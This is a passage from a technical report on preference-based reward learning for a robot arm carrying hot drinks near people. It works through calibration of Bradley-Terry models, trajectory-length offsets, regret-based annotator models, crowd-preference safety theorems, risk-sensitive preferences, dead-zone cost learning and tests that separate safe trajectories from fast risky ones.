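| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.202 |

Increasing the gap from 1.39 to 4 slightly reduces the loss on the eight labels that favour the slow pass, but increases the loss on the other two by much more.

Most preference data looks more like the third column. Sun and his co-authors point out that in language-model training a response typically appears in only one comparison, and robot datasets often have one label per pair as well. Similar pairs can sometimes stand in for repeated labels. Suppose a hundred pairs each contain a slow wide pass and a fast close one in a different kitchen, with one annotator per pair, and eighty annotators choose the slow pass. A reward model whose only inputs are clearance and speed has to give all hundred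 pairs roughly the same gap, and the best gap is again 1.39.

A network that takes the whole video as input can distinguish the kitchens. It can fit all hundred labels by giving the slow pass a probability near 1 in eighty kitchens and near 0 in the other twenty, after which widening the reward gaps between the two passes keeps lowering the loss. In a new kitchen, its prediction will probably be far too close to 0 or 1. The gaps stop growing when training ends or when a penalty on large weights balances the gain. The model's confidence therefore depends on how long training ran and how strong the penalty was, as well as on how much people agreed.

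Repeated labels don't help when all the annotators agree. If 90% of people would choose the slow pass, ten annotators will still all choose it about 35% of the time, and a unanimous vote has no finite best gap. This is especially likely for safety pairs, because people seldom disagree about them and some protocols label them by rule. In the racing experiments by Kazantzidis's group, the preferred clip in a pair of safe clips gets a label of 0.75, which has a best gap of 1.10, while the only safe clip in a pair gets a label of 1, which has no finite best gap. A model trained on such labels may well be most overconfident on the safe-versus-risky pairs.

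Lopsided pairs also make the gap hard to estimate. A small error in the probability corresponds to an error in the gap $1/(\beta P(1-P))$ times as large. With $\beta = 1$, an error of one percentage point in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the gap at $P = 0.5$, but about 0.5 at $P = 0.98$. Sun and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that the items compared should be fairly close in reward. For the cup, the builder could add passes of intermediate speed and clearance, then sum the well-measured gaps between them to estimate the large gap between slow and fast.

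### Trajectories of different lengths

Adding the same constant to both returns leaves the probability unchanged, but adding the same constant to every step's reward changes it if the trajectories have different numbers of steps. In the cup example, subtracting 0.5 from each step's reward gives the slow pass −0.2 per step for ten steps and the fast pass −0.3 per step for five. The returns become −2.0 and −1.5, so the gap is −0.5 and the probability that the slow pass wins falls from 0.88 to 0.38. The fast pass is now more likely to win, even though each of its steps still scores lower than every step of the slow pass.

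In general, adding $c$ to each step changes the gap by $c$ times the difference in length:

$$\Delta' = \Delta + c\,(T_A - T_B)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. For the two cup passes, the gap becomes $2 + 5c$, and the order flips once $c$ falls below −0.4.

In many datasets, all segments have the same length, so $T_A - T_B$ is zero for every pair and $c$ has no effect on the training loss. The original model and the one with 0.5 subtracted also get identical scores on any held-out test that uses equal-length segments. The choices therefore do not determine the offset, which depends instead on incidental details such as the network's initial weights. When the model is then used to score whole trajectories, a high offset favours slow ones and a low offset favours fast ones, regardless of which people prefer. A safety evaluation that uses only equal-length clips would not detect this.

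A policy trained on the reward can have the same problem. Knox and colleagues consider loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began, such as moving the cup out and back. If some loop has a positive total reward and there is no time limit or discounting, the robot collects the most reward by never finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, finishing is always better than carrying on, and a robot whose reward has a sufficiently negative offset may cut past the person to finish sooner. The group tested this in 90 small gridworlds, simulated tasks in which an agent moves between squares. They compared training a policy on a learned function as a reward with simply taking the action the function rates highest. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

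Knox and colleagues partly remedy this by including clips that run past the end of the task and fixing the reward at zero for every step after the end. If one five-step clip has only two steps before the task ends and another has all five, adding an offset $c$ to the reward for each step before the end changes the difference between their total rewards by $3c$, so people's choices carry some information about the offset. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the learned values closer to the correct ones, but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing the task often remains.

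Averaging the rewards over the steps removes the offset, since it shifts both averages equally. The cup passes then score 0.3 and 0.2, the gap is 0.1, and the probability is 0.52. This is close to 0.5 only because $\beta$ is still 1, and a $\beta$ of 20 would restore the 0.88. Averaging also dilutes brief events, which is a worse drawback. A near miss that costs 2 points lowers the average by 0.4 in a five-step trajectory and by 0.2 in a ten-step one, so a robot could improve its score by taking extra steps after a near miss. The policy also usually trains on the sum, in which case the probabilities describe a different quantity from the one the robot maximises.

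Training on whole trajectories of unequal length lets people's choices determine the offset. But if the safe trajectory is longer in every pair, a higher offset improves the fit wherever people chose the safe one, and the model can fit those choices using duration alone. Replaying each path at two speeds also helps here, because it separates clearance from slowness in the dataset.

A robot's per-step reward needs more than the correct order of steps to rank trajectories correctly. In the cup example, subtracting 0.5 from each per-step reward preserves the order of the rewards but reverses the order of the trajectories. Sun's group argue that a reward model for language models doesn't need accurate probabilities, because any transformation of the reward that preserves its order leads to the same choice of output. This is correct for a score given to a whole response, but it doesn't extend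 to per-step rewards.

### Do people judge the return or the regret?

The formulas so far assume that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Christiano's group assumed this in 2017, and most later work has done the same. Knox's group proposed a different quantity, the regret, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). For a segment $\sigma$ in a world where actions have certain outcomes,

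$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$ if it behaved perfectly from then on. The regret is how much the segment has cost the robot compared with the best it could have done. The probability of a choice is again a logistic function, but of the difference in regrets, with the lower regret favoured.

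The two assumptions lead to different predictions for a short clip that ends just before a collision. For example, two five-step clips might begin in the same state. In one, the arm carries the cup along a wide path. In the other, it swings towards the person's shoulder, and the clip stops one step before contact, so its return doesn't include the collision. If every step in both clips earns 0.2, both returns are 1.0 and the return model gives a probability of 0.5. If the second clip earned a little extra for speed, the model would give it a probability above 0.5.

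To calculate the regret, suppose the arm can still collect a reward of 2 after the wide clip but only −1 after the other clip, because it can no longer stop in time. The highest total reward from the shared starting state is 3. The regrets are then 0 and 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 of choosing the wide clip.

This result depends on the collision being unavoidable. If the arm could still brake, $V^*$ would be almost as high at the end of the second clip as at the end of the first, and the regret would be small, because $V^*$ assumes perfect behaviour from there on. An annotator might judge the second clip more harshly. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between return and regret that assumes only that annotators understand how the policy they are watching behaves and can extrapolate from that. Under this model, someone who has seen this arm fail to brake before would mark the clip down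 even though a better-controlled arm could have stopped.

Return also depends on luck in a way that regret doesn't. Suppose each close pass carries a 1 in 20 chance that the person moves, knocks the cup and gets burned, and the penalty for a burn is 20. On average, nineteen in twenty clips of a close pass show no burn, so their return includes no penalty. When outcomes are uncertain, regret is calculated from the expected outcome instead of the actual one, so every close pass gets a penalty of 1.0 whether or not anyone is burned. If annotators judge clips by regret, the model can learn that close passes are bad from a dataset with no burns.

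Knox and colleagues report that regret explained a dataset of human choices better than return did, and that learning with regret took fewer labels. They left deep neural networks to future work, so this is only indirect evidence about people who watch videos of robot arms. Many annotators also won't have the knowledge needed to judge regret, which requires some idea of what the arm could have done instead, including how quickly it can stop. Knox and colleagues say that regret doesn't describe all human preferences, though they think people rarely judge a segment by its rewards alone.

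Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret but the training code assumes return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other, by the amount that the action falls short. For the cup, the penalty would come when the arm commits to the close path, before it touches anyone. This is less harmful than it sounds, because an exact advantage function has the same best policies as the true reward, and in the gridworlds policies learned faster from it. But the advantage depends on what a particular robot can do, so a penalty that suits an arm with a stopping distance of 20 cm will be wrong for one that stops within 5 cm. A learned advantage function can also have any offset, whereas the exact one has a fixed offset because its best value in every state is zero.

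When people compare complete trajectories, it largely stops mattering whether they judge by regret or by return. The difference in regret equals the difference in return if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the value of the starting state cancels and the final state has no value left to count. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives these conditions. *Repairing Reward Functions* simulates its annotators on full trajectories because segment labels based on summed reward don't match human judgements. For the hot-drink robot, full trajectories look like the better choice, since they include any collision and the builder can deal with the unequal lengths. A builder who has to use segments can avoid cutting them just before the cup reaches the person.

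### Reading both videos at once

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each trajectory separately, and the two scores are combined only in the loss. Robometer instead computes its preference output from both videos together, but it uses the same logistic function and is trained with the same cross-entropy loss. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, argue that processing the videos together lets the network compare them directly instead of first placing each one on a common scale.

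They trained both versions and tested them on recordings from scenes that weren't in the training data, some with types of robot that were also new. They measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the final reward the model gave each execution and the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful executions. It was 0.325 for the Bradley-Terry version and 0.655 for the version that sees both videos (the paper's text gives 0.655, but its table gives 0.643). If there were no ties, the two versions would have put about 66% and 83% of pairs in the right order.

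This is a large improvement in ranking, but it isn't evidence about calibration, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities. As Liang's group define it, the measure tests only the progress rewards that the network learned alongside the preference output. In a separate test, the preference output picked the better execution in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality, with a range of 75% to 90% across six sets of recordings. If the output were calibrated, its average confidence in its picks on those pairs would also be about 82.5%, but that average can't be determined from the accuracy figure.

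The two-video design also lacks some of Bradley-Terry's guarantees. With Bradley-Terry, swapping the two trajectories always turns 0.88 into 0.12. Robometer's network reads the videos in sequence, and its structure doesn't guarantee that the two orders give probabilities that add up to 1, although its designers randomise the order during training. A builder can run both orders and average the results. The comparisons can also be inconsistent with one another, so slow could beat medium, medium beat fast, and fast beat slow. Allowing such cycles may describe people's preferences better, but a cycle leaves no single ranking to act on. Comparing ten candidate trajectories also takes 45 pairs of videos, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs only ten scores.

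Changing the architecture doesn't fix the overconfidence either. Liang and colleagues build Robometer's pairs by rule, so every label is 0 or 1 and the output can keep growing just as a score gap can. The labels also indicate which execution completes the task better. Both cup passes put the cup on the table, so a model that had learned this perfectly would have no basis for ranking the slow one higher. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train Robometer to predict safety-critical states and that it has no direct access to contact forces. They suggest adding a safety output trained on safety labels.

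## When preferences are enough to put safe behaviour first

A reward model fitted to annotators' choices learns how much they dislike danger and how much they like speed, neatness and everything else that affects their answers. If they dislike danger strongly enough, the model will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, even when they disagree about the other qualities. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) worked out how strong that dislike must be.

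### How strongly annotators must dislike danger

Lin and Brown divide the reward an annotator attaches to each step into two parts. The personal part covers tastes such as speed and differs from one annotator $z$ to the next. The shared part is $-K$ if the step is unsafe and zero otherwise. The annotator judges a trajectory by the total:

$$u(\tau, z) = \sum_t \big[\, r_{\text{user}}(s_t, a_t, z) + r_{\text{share}}(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

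Their theorem is about a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices at once. With unlimited data, the model scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and the maximum is the largest personal reward, positive or negative, that any annotator attaches to any step. If trajectories have 50 steps and personal rewards lie between −1 and 1, $K$ must exceed 100.

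The factor $2L$ comes from the worst case, in which an annotator finds every step of the safe trajectory as unpleasant as possible, for a total of −50, and every step of the unsafe one as pleasant as possible, for a total of +50. The unsafe trajectory has only one unsafe step, so the penalty for that step has to exceed the difference of 100. If it does, every annotator prefers the safe trajectory in every such pair.

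The rest of the proof deals with pooling the choices. Earlier work showed that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices orders trajectories by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a trajectory wins against all trajectories in the set. If everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one does at least as well against every trajectory in the set, so its count is higher.

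For preferences to put safe behaviour first, annotators have to agree on which steps are unsafe and be able to see them. If the camera hides the clearance, an annotator can't penalise a close pass, which has the same effect as setting $K$ to zero. Annotators also have to judge complete trajectories, since a clip that stops before the cup reaches the person contains no penalty. The data has to cover every pair in a finite set of trajectories, but a real dataset might not include a single cup near a shoulder. The Borda result also assumes that the model can give each trajectory any score, while a network that adds up per-step rewards has less freedom.

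The proof assumes that people choose without error, but this matters less. If annotators make the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model describes, they are still more likely to choose the trajectory that everyone prefers over any alternative, so the ranking stays the same. However, the theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap between scores. When the choices are unanimous, the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the probability calculated from that gap.

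$K$ describes the annotators, so the builder can't increase it directly. However, a rule that a safe clip always beats an unsafe one has a similar effect on the labels.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If personal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference over 50 steps is 50, so a $K$ just above 50 is enough. Unsafe trajectories also often have several unsafe steps, and each one subtracts another $K$. Lin and Brown used a $K$ of 10 in their experiments because a larger penalty made it harder for their simulated agents to explore. In one task, personal rewards went up to 1 and segments had 64 steps, so the theorem would have required a $K$ above 128, but the learned reward still gave safe trajectories higher values than unsafe ones.

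### A calibrated model that favours the unsafe trajectory

When $K$ is too small, the model can describe the annotators' preferences perfectly and still rank an unsafe trajectory first. Suppose $K$ is 20 and two trajectories each last 50 steps. In the first, the arm moves briskly, which the annotator values at 1 per step, but the cup comes too close to the person for one step, so the total is 50 − 20 = 30. In the second, the arm keeps its distance and moves in a way the annotator values at 0.5 per step, for a total of 25.

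The unsafe trajectory scores higher by 5. With $\beta = 1$, the annotator chooses it with probability 0.993. A model that outputs 0.993 is calibrated on this pair, so recalibrating it would not help, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm that probability.

Small changes in $K$ have a large effect, since the annotator is indifferent at $K = 25$ but chooses the safe trajectory with probability 0.993 at $K = 30$. The length of the violation also matters. With $K = 20$, keeping the cup too close for two steps instead of one lowers the unsafe total to 10, and the annotator strongly prefers the safe trajectory. Brief violations are therefore the most likely to be preferred despite the penalty, and they are also the hardest to see on video.

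### When one group supplies most of the labels

Annotators who agree about safety can still disagree about speed. Another theorem by Lin and Brown gives a condition under which one group's tastes decide the whole ranking. Call a pair disputed if some annotators prefer one trajectory and others prefer the other. If group $k$ supplies a share $p_k$ of the data, the learned ranking is exactly that group's ranking whenever

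$$p_k > \frac{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}{N_{\min} + |\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of trajectories. To find $N_{\min}$, count how many trajectories group $k$ ranks between the two members of each disputed pair, and take the smallest count.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because $N_{\min}$ is always zero if there is any dispute. Suppose the group ranks a slow pass above a medium one, and a medium one above a fast one, while someone else ranks fast above slow. That person must also disagree with the group about slow and medium, or about medium and fast, since otherwise they would rank slow above fast. The same argument applies to any disputed pair with another trajectory ranked between them, so at least one disputed pair must be adjacent in the group's ranking. The threshold is therefore $1 - 1/|\mathcal{T}|$, or 99% of the data for a set of 100 trajectories.

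The paper's appendix gives a tighter, more informative version for annotators who never rank two trajectories equal. It implies that a bare majority decides every disputed pair when two groups rank the safe trajectories in exactly opposite orders and do the same with the unsafe ones.

Lin and Brown tested the effect of imbalance by letting one group supply ten times as much data as the other. In one task, a simulated ball could move along a corridor. The majority wanted it to stay still, the minority wanted it to move fast, and both penalised leaving the corridor. In the other task, a simulated two-legged runner had to obey a speed limit. The majority wanted it to run in one direction and the minority in the opposite direction. In both tasks, the learned reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, and higher for trajectories that suited the majority than for those that suited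 the minority.

So the agreement about safety held despite the imbalance, as the first theorem would suggest. But the two groups agreed because a formula produced all the labels and applied the same safety penalty to both. The tasks were also simulated locomotion, with no manipulation and no people nearby.

The imbalance caused more trouble when the researchers added the learned reward to the reward for a new task. Averaged over six simulated tasks and different weightings of the two rewards, task performance fell from 1.07 to 0.93 times that of a method with access to the true safety penalty, and safety violations rose from 35% to 45% of those of a policy trained on the task reward alone. Lin and Brown got better results by learning several behaviours from the preferences and training a higher-level policy to switch between them. With imbalanced data, violations were then 3–4% of the same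 baseline.

Real annotators may also differ in how much danger they tolerate. Lin and Brown conclude that such annotators all agree only on rejecting what the most tolerant person would reject. If most annotators want the cup to stay 30 cm away but a few accept 10 cm, the only passes they all reject are those closer than 10 cm. Most annotators may prefer a wider pass to one at 20 cm while the others prefer the 20 cm pass, so the make-up of the group affects its rank.

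### When harm is possible but uncertain

Both theorems compare trajectories whose outcomes are already known. In reality, the person may move as the cup goes by, so choosing the fast pass means choosing a small chance of a burn. People's choices then depend on both their attitude to risk and how bad they think a burn is.

Most reward learning assumes expected utility. The value of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

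$$V_{\text{EU}}(A) = \sum_i p_i\, u_i$$

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, compare this with cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under uncertainty. It replaces the utilities and the probabilities with distorted versions:

$$V_{\text{CPT}}(A) = \sum_i \pi_i\, v(u_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the reference point that separates gains from losses. The function $v$ maps a gain of size $g$ to $g^{\alpha}$ and a loss of the same size to $-\lambda g^{\eta}$, so a $\lambda$ above 1 gives losses extra weight. The decision weights $\pi_i$ come from the function $w(p) = \exp(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma})$, which gives rare events more weight than their probability when $\gamma$ is below 1. In both cases, the probability of choosing one action over another is still the logistic function of their difference in value.

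The two models can give different results for the cup. Suppose the slow pass has a certain utility of 1.5. The fast pass has a utility of −20 if it burns the person, which happens 1 time in 100, and 2 otherwise. The expected utility of the fast pass is then 1.78, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability of choosing the slow pass is 0.43.

The calculation for cumulative prospect theory uses the parameters that Tung and colleagues list for its developers, Tversky and Kahneman. Both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are 0.88, $\lambda$ is 2.25, and the exponent in the weighting function is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With a reference point of zero, the 1% chance of a burn gets a weight of about 0.057. The slow pass is then worth 1.43 and the fast pass −0.05. The probability of choosing the slow pass rises to 0.81, making it the favourite even though the outcomes and their utilities are unchanged.

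A reward model that assumes expected utility can match this 0.81 only by changing a utility. If the other two stay fixed, the penalty for a burn has to rise from 20 to 196. Even with this higher penalty, the model can undervalue safety when the risk falls. If the chance of a burn drops to 1 in 1,000, the refitted model predicts that people will choose the slow pass 43% of the time, whereas the annotator described by prospect theory would choose it 58% of the time. The model therefore ranks the more dangerous option first, while the annotator would usually choose the safer one.

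Tung and colleagues tested the mismatch in a two-dimensional simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take seven types of action, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers simulated each one 50 times per scene to get a spread of outcomes. They scored the outcomes on clearance, disturbance to pedestrians, progress, smoothness and collisions. Simulated users then chose between actions. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with moderate or strong risk sensitivity.

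One learner assumed expected utility, and another estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. Regret here is the value lost when the learned model picks a different action from the one the user would pick. Each learner did better when its assumption matched the simulated user. With risk-sensitive users, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With expected-utility users, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it perform worse.

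These results show that the wrong assumption can do damage, but they don't show how often real annotators of robot videos are risk-sensitive like the users in the experiments. The experiments involved no people, and Tung and colleagues call them preliminary. The method also relies on comparisons between spreads of outcomes, whereas annotators usually see one video of each action. An annotator who sees a single video of a fast pass in which nobody moves learns little about the 1 in 100 passes in which somebody does.

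### Why a ranking has no safety threshold

A reward model can rank every pair of trajectories correctly and still not show which ones are safe. Preferences depend only on differences between returns, so a return of 30 could belong to a safe trajectory in one model and an unsafe one in another. If all ten of a robot's candidate movements bring a cup too close to a person, the robot will carry out the highest-ranked one even though it is unsafe.

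Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, fix a zero point with yes/no safety labels. They learn a cost, which works like a reward with the sign reversed, so people prefer the trajectory with the lower cost. They then treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary threshold trajectory that sits exactly at the safety limit. If that trajectory has a learned cost of zero, the probability that a trajectory $\tau$ is safe is

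$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau)}}$$

where $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned cost. A trajectory with a cost of −1.5 has a 0.82 probability of being safe, and one with a cost of 0 is as likely to be safe as not.

This is enough to classify single trajectories, but not to control an average. In the safe reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues use, the policy has to keep its expected cost below a limit, and that average depends on how large the costs are. For example, if nine executions each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth goes badly and has a cost of 150, the average is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. A model could give the nine a learned cost of −1 and the bad one +3. It ranks and classifies all ten correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.6, below the learned limit of zero, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

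Li and colleagues argue that this happens often because safety costs have heavy tails. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to incur further costs on the next step, so a few executions have very large costs. They argue that Bradley-Terry models tend to produce a more symmetric cost distribution and therefore underestimate the average cost.

The pairwise loss doesn't require the scores to be symmetric, so this is a claim about what tends to happen in training. The experiments give a plausible reason. A program labelled the robot comparisons using the true costs. If it always picks the lower cost, trajectories with costs of 30 and 150 get the same labels when compared with a trajectory with a cost of 10, so the labels contain no information about how long the tail is.

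### Pushing unsafe costs upwards with a dead zone

To correct the underestimate, Li and colleagues change the loss for unsafe trajectories. With $\epsilon = 1$ for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the new safety loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\big[\, \epsilon \log \sigma(-\hat{C}) + (1-\epsilon) \log \sigma(\hat{C} - \delta) \,\big]$$

The only change is $\delta$, which creates a dead zone between 0 and $\delta$. The loss now pushes unsafe trajectories towards costs above $\delta$ instead of above 0. For an unsafe trajectory with a cost of 0, setting $\delta$ to 1 increases the upward push on the cost from 0.50 to 0.73.

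They prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, every unsafe trajectory ends up with a higher cost than it would without the dead zone. They describe this as a heavier tail, but they prove only that the costs are higher. Under the proof's assumptions, with enough training, the extra cost approaches $\delta$ for every unsafe trajectory, whether it involved a light touch or a serious collision. This usefully raises the average cost, but doesn't recover the shape of the true tail.

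The full method produced safer policies. In all six simulated tasks, they kept their average cost under the limit, while policies trained with a standard Bradley-Terry cost exceeded it in five. In Goal, where a robot drives to a target and avoids obstacles, the limit was 20. The full method had an average cost of 18.50 and the standard one 26.97, with returns of 23.41 and 24.26 respectively. In Button, which has moving obstacles and a limit of 40, the costs were 37.51 and 50.78.

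Li and colleagues then varied $\delta$ on the Goal task. The distance in the table is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much shifting it takes to turn the learned cost distribution into the true one.

| $\delta$ | True average cost (limit 20) | Return | Distance from true cost distribution | Accuracy of the cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 38.9 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 33.5 | 85% |
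| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 16.8 | 87% |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 29.1 | 88% |

A $\delta$ of 1 matches the true costs most closely, while a $\delta$ of 2 gives the safest policy and the highest accuracy but a lower return. Builders would have to tune $\delta$ according to what they want from the model.

The dead zone wasn't enough by itself. With the cost model trained only on data collected in advance, the average cost on Goal was 22.70, again over the limit. Also labelling some of the new policy's own trajectories and adjusting $\delta$ during training reduced it to 18.50.

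One result doesn't fit their explanation. In a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the standard method exceeded the limit and the new one didn't, yet the two cost distributions were almost equally far from the true one, at 6.0 and 5.9. Something other than the shape of the distribution must explain the difference.

"Safe" is also a weaker requirement in these tasks than it is for the cup. On Goal, each collision adds 1 to the cost, so a policy that meets the limit of 20 can still average more than 18 collisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. A limit on the average suits a robot that occasionally bumps into a box, but a robot handling hot drinks near people has to meet the requirement in every execution.

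### Safer policies without better probabilities

The dead zone makes the model deliberately pessimistic, which moves its probabilities away from people's answers. Suppose half of the annotators call a trajectory unsafe. If the safety loss alone determines the cost, the standard version settles at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. With a dead zone, the cost settles at $\delta/2$. Solving for other levels of agreement gives these probabilities that the trajectory is unsafe:

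| Share of annotators who call it unsafe | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Reading the probability of "unsafe" from the altered term of the loss doesn't help. At a cost of 0.5 with $\delta = 1$, that term gives a 0.38 probability of unsafe, and the unaltered term gives a 0.38 probability of safe. These add up to 0.76 instead of 1, so they can't both be right.

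The predicted probability that people prefer the safe trajectory also shifts. If 80% of people choose the slow cup pass, the gap between the two passes should be 1.39. Raising the cost of the fast pass by 1 increases the gap to 2.39 and the probability from 0.8 to 0.92. The pairwise loss, still in the training objective, partly counteracts this. But Li and colleagues also add a term that favours widely spread costs, because larger differences gave the policy a clearer signal and sped up its training. That term will tend to widen the gaps further.

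This could still improve a model's calibration if the model was underconfident to begin with. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they don't compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The paper describes the adjustment of $\delta$ during training as calibration, but the adjustment compares only the share of trajectories with a learned cost above zero and the share labelled unsafe. If 30 of 100 trajectories are unsafe and the model flags 30 of the safe ones instead, the two shares still match.

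A low violation rate is little evidence that the learned costs are accurate. In the same experiments, RLSF, which learns a yes/no cost for each step, had the lowest true cost in all six tasks. On Goal, however, its learned cost averaged about 90 when the true cost was about 8. This large overestimate of the danger kept the policy safe but reduced its return to 5.78, about a quarter of what the other methods achieved.

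## Testing whether the reward separates safe behaviour from faster risky behaviour

Lin and Brown's condition for putting safe behaviour first depends on how strongly annotators dislike danger, which a builder can't read directly from a dataset. The builder therefore has to test the finished reward model for *separation*, or how reliably it scores safe trajectories above fast risky ones. The result depends heavily on which pairs of trajectories the test includes.

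### Which pairs to compare

Failed executions also tend to be unsafe. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks simulated robots against safety rules throughout each execution, reports about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity in failed executions as in successful ones. If a test compares successful executions with failed ones, a reward model can often pick the safer execution just by detecting which one failed.

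A better test for the hot-drink robot replays a wide path and a close path at two speeds each, giving four executions of each scene. The training data should include the same combinations. The cup reaches the table every time, but only the wide passes meet the clearance requirement. The comparison table shows how three hypothetical reward models would perform on this test. One rewards clearance, one rewards slowness, and one rewards only delivering the cup.

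| Pair | Safe trajectory | Values clearance | Values slowness | Values completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wide, fast close | Slow wide | Right | Right | Tie |
| Fast wide, slow close | Fast wide | Right | Wrong | Tie |
| Slow wide, slow close | Slow wide | Right | Tie | Tie |
| Fast wide, fast close | Fast wide | Right | Tie | Tie |
| Slow wide, fast wide | Both | Tie | Picks slow | Tie |

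This report is about comparing slow motions with wide clearance to fast motions with little clearance, but the model that rewards slowness also passes this test. The last three rows are control pairs, which differ only in clearance or only in speed.

A reward model can favour slowness by accident. Suppose it outputs the fraction of the task completed so far at each step, and the builder sums these outputs. A ten-step pass earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5, and a five-step pass earns 0.2 + 0.4 + … + 1.0 = 3.0. The slower pass earns 2.5 more, regardless of how close the cup comes to anyone.

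Control pairs can also show why a model fails. Suppose a model scores the fast wide pass 0.5 above the fast close one and 0.8 above the slow wide one. The slow wide pass then scores 0.3 below the fast close pass, because the model rewards clearance but rewards speed more.

The "safe" label should come from the written requirement, and the builder should record people's choices separately, because people may prefer the fast close pass. The label also shouldn't depend on speed by accident. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes a scoring scheme that caps an execution's total at 0.339 out of 1 when its safety label is low, so good progress can't make up for danger. But that safety label also reflects "excessive actions" and abrupt changes of state, so a fast, wide pass could lose safety marks for its speed. If speed is itself a hazard, perhaps because the drink could slosh out, a separate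 limit on speed or acceleration is clearer.

Each execution should be recorded with whether it finished, how long it took and its smallest safety margin. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a near miss is defined only relative to a declared threshold, and that a robot can avoid collisions by stopping in every task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) interprets safety cost alongside task completion and episode length, because a low cost can mean that the episode ended before the robot reached its goal.

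*Assistax* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robots that assist a person, comes close to varying speed and safety separately. It assigns separate weights to a preferred speed range, a preferred contact-force range and a penalty for repeated contacts. These preferences are hand-written formulas added to the training reward, so a builder would still have to generate pairs of safe and faster risky behaviour and score them with a learned model.

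Results should be reported for each hazard, since a model might detect a tilted cup but miss a brief knock. Tests should also cover combinations of hazards. When Merker and colleagues generated movements for an arm carrying a knife past a cat and a stove, few of the movements kept clear of both, so comparisons that would teach the arm to balance the two were rare. A random sample from such a collection would also contain few of these comparisons, so the builder would have to generate more on purpose.

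The pairs should also come from the same kind of data the model will score in use. Wan and colleagues cite a case in which one model's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos and videos generated by a world model.

### Pairwise accuracy, the ROC curve and score gaps

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the safe trajectory in pair $i$ minus the score of the risky one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which this gap is positive, with half credit for ties:

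$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i = 0]\Big)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) ignores the pairing. Suppose the builder calls every trajectory above some score safe. The ROC curve plots the share of safe trajectories that pass this threshold against the share of unsafe ones that pass it, as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen safe trajectory $S$ outscores a randomly chosen unsafe one $U$, again with half credit for ties:

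$$\text{AUC} = P\big(R(S) > R(U)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(R(S) = R(U)\big)$$

Random guessing would score 0.5 on both measures. The measures can differ because AUC also compares trajectories from different scenes. Suppose the safe and risky passes score 3 and 2 in one kitchen, and 13 and 12 in another. Pairwise accuracy is 1.0, but AUC is 0.75, because the safe pass in the first kitchen scores below the risky pass in the second. This difference between kitchens would be a problem for a robot that accepts any movement above a fixed score, but not for one choosing between two movements in the same kitchen.

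Pairwise accuracy also counts a correct ranking the same whether the score gap is 0.01 or 5. The distribution of gaps shows this difference, and its median, lowest few per cent and share below zero are worth reporting. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the size of a gap can be interpreted only by comparing it with other gaps from the same model, such as those on the speed controls.

All three measures can look good when most of the pairs are easy. Suppose a model scores every failure 1, every safe success 5 and every fast risky success 6. In the test, 80 comparisons pair a safe success with a failure, and 20 pair a safe success with a fast risky one.

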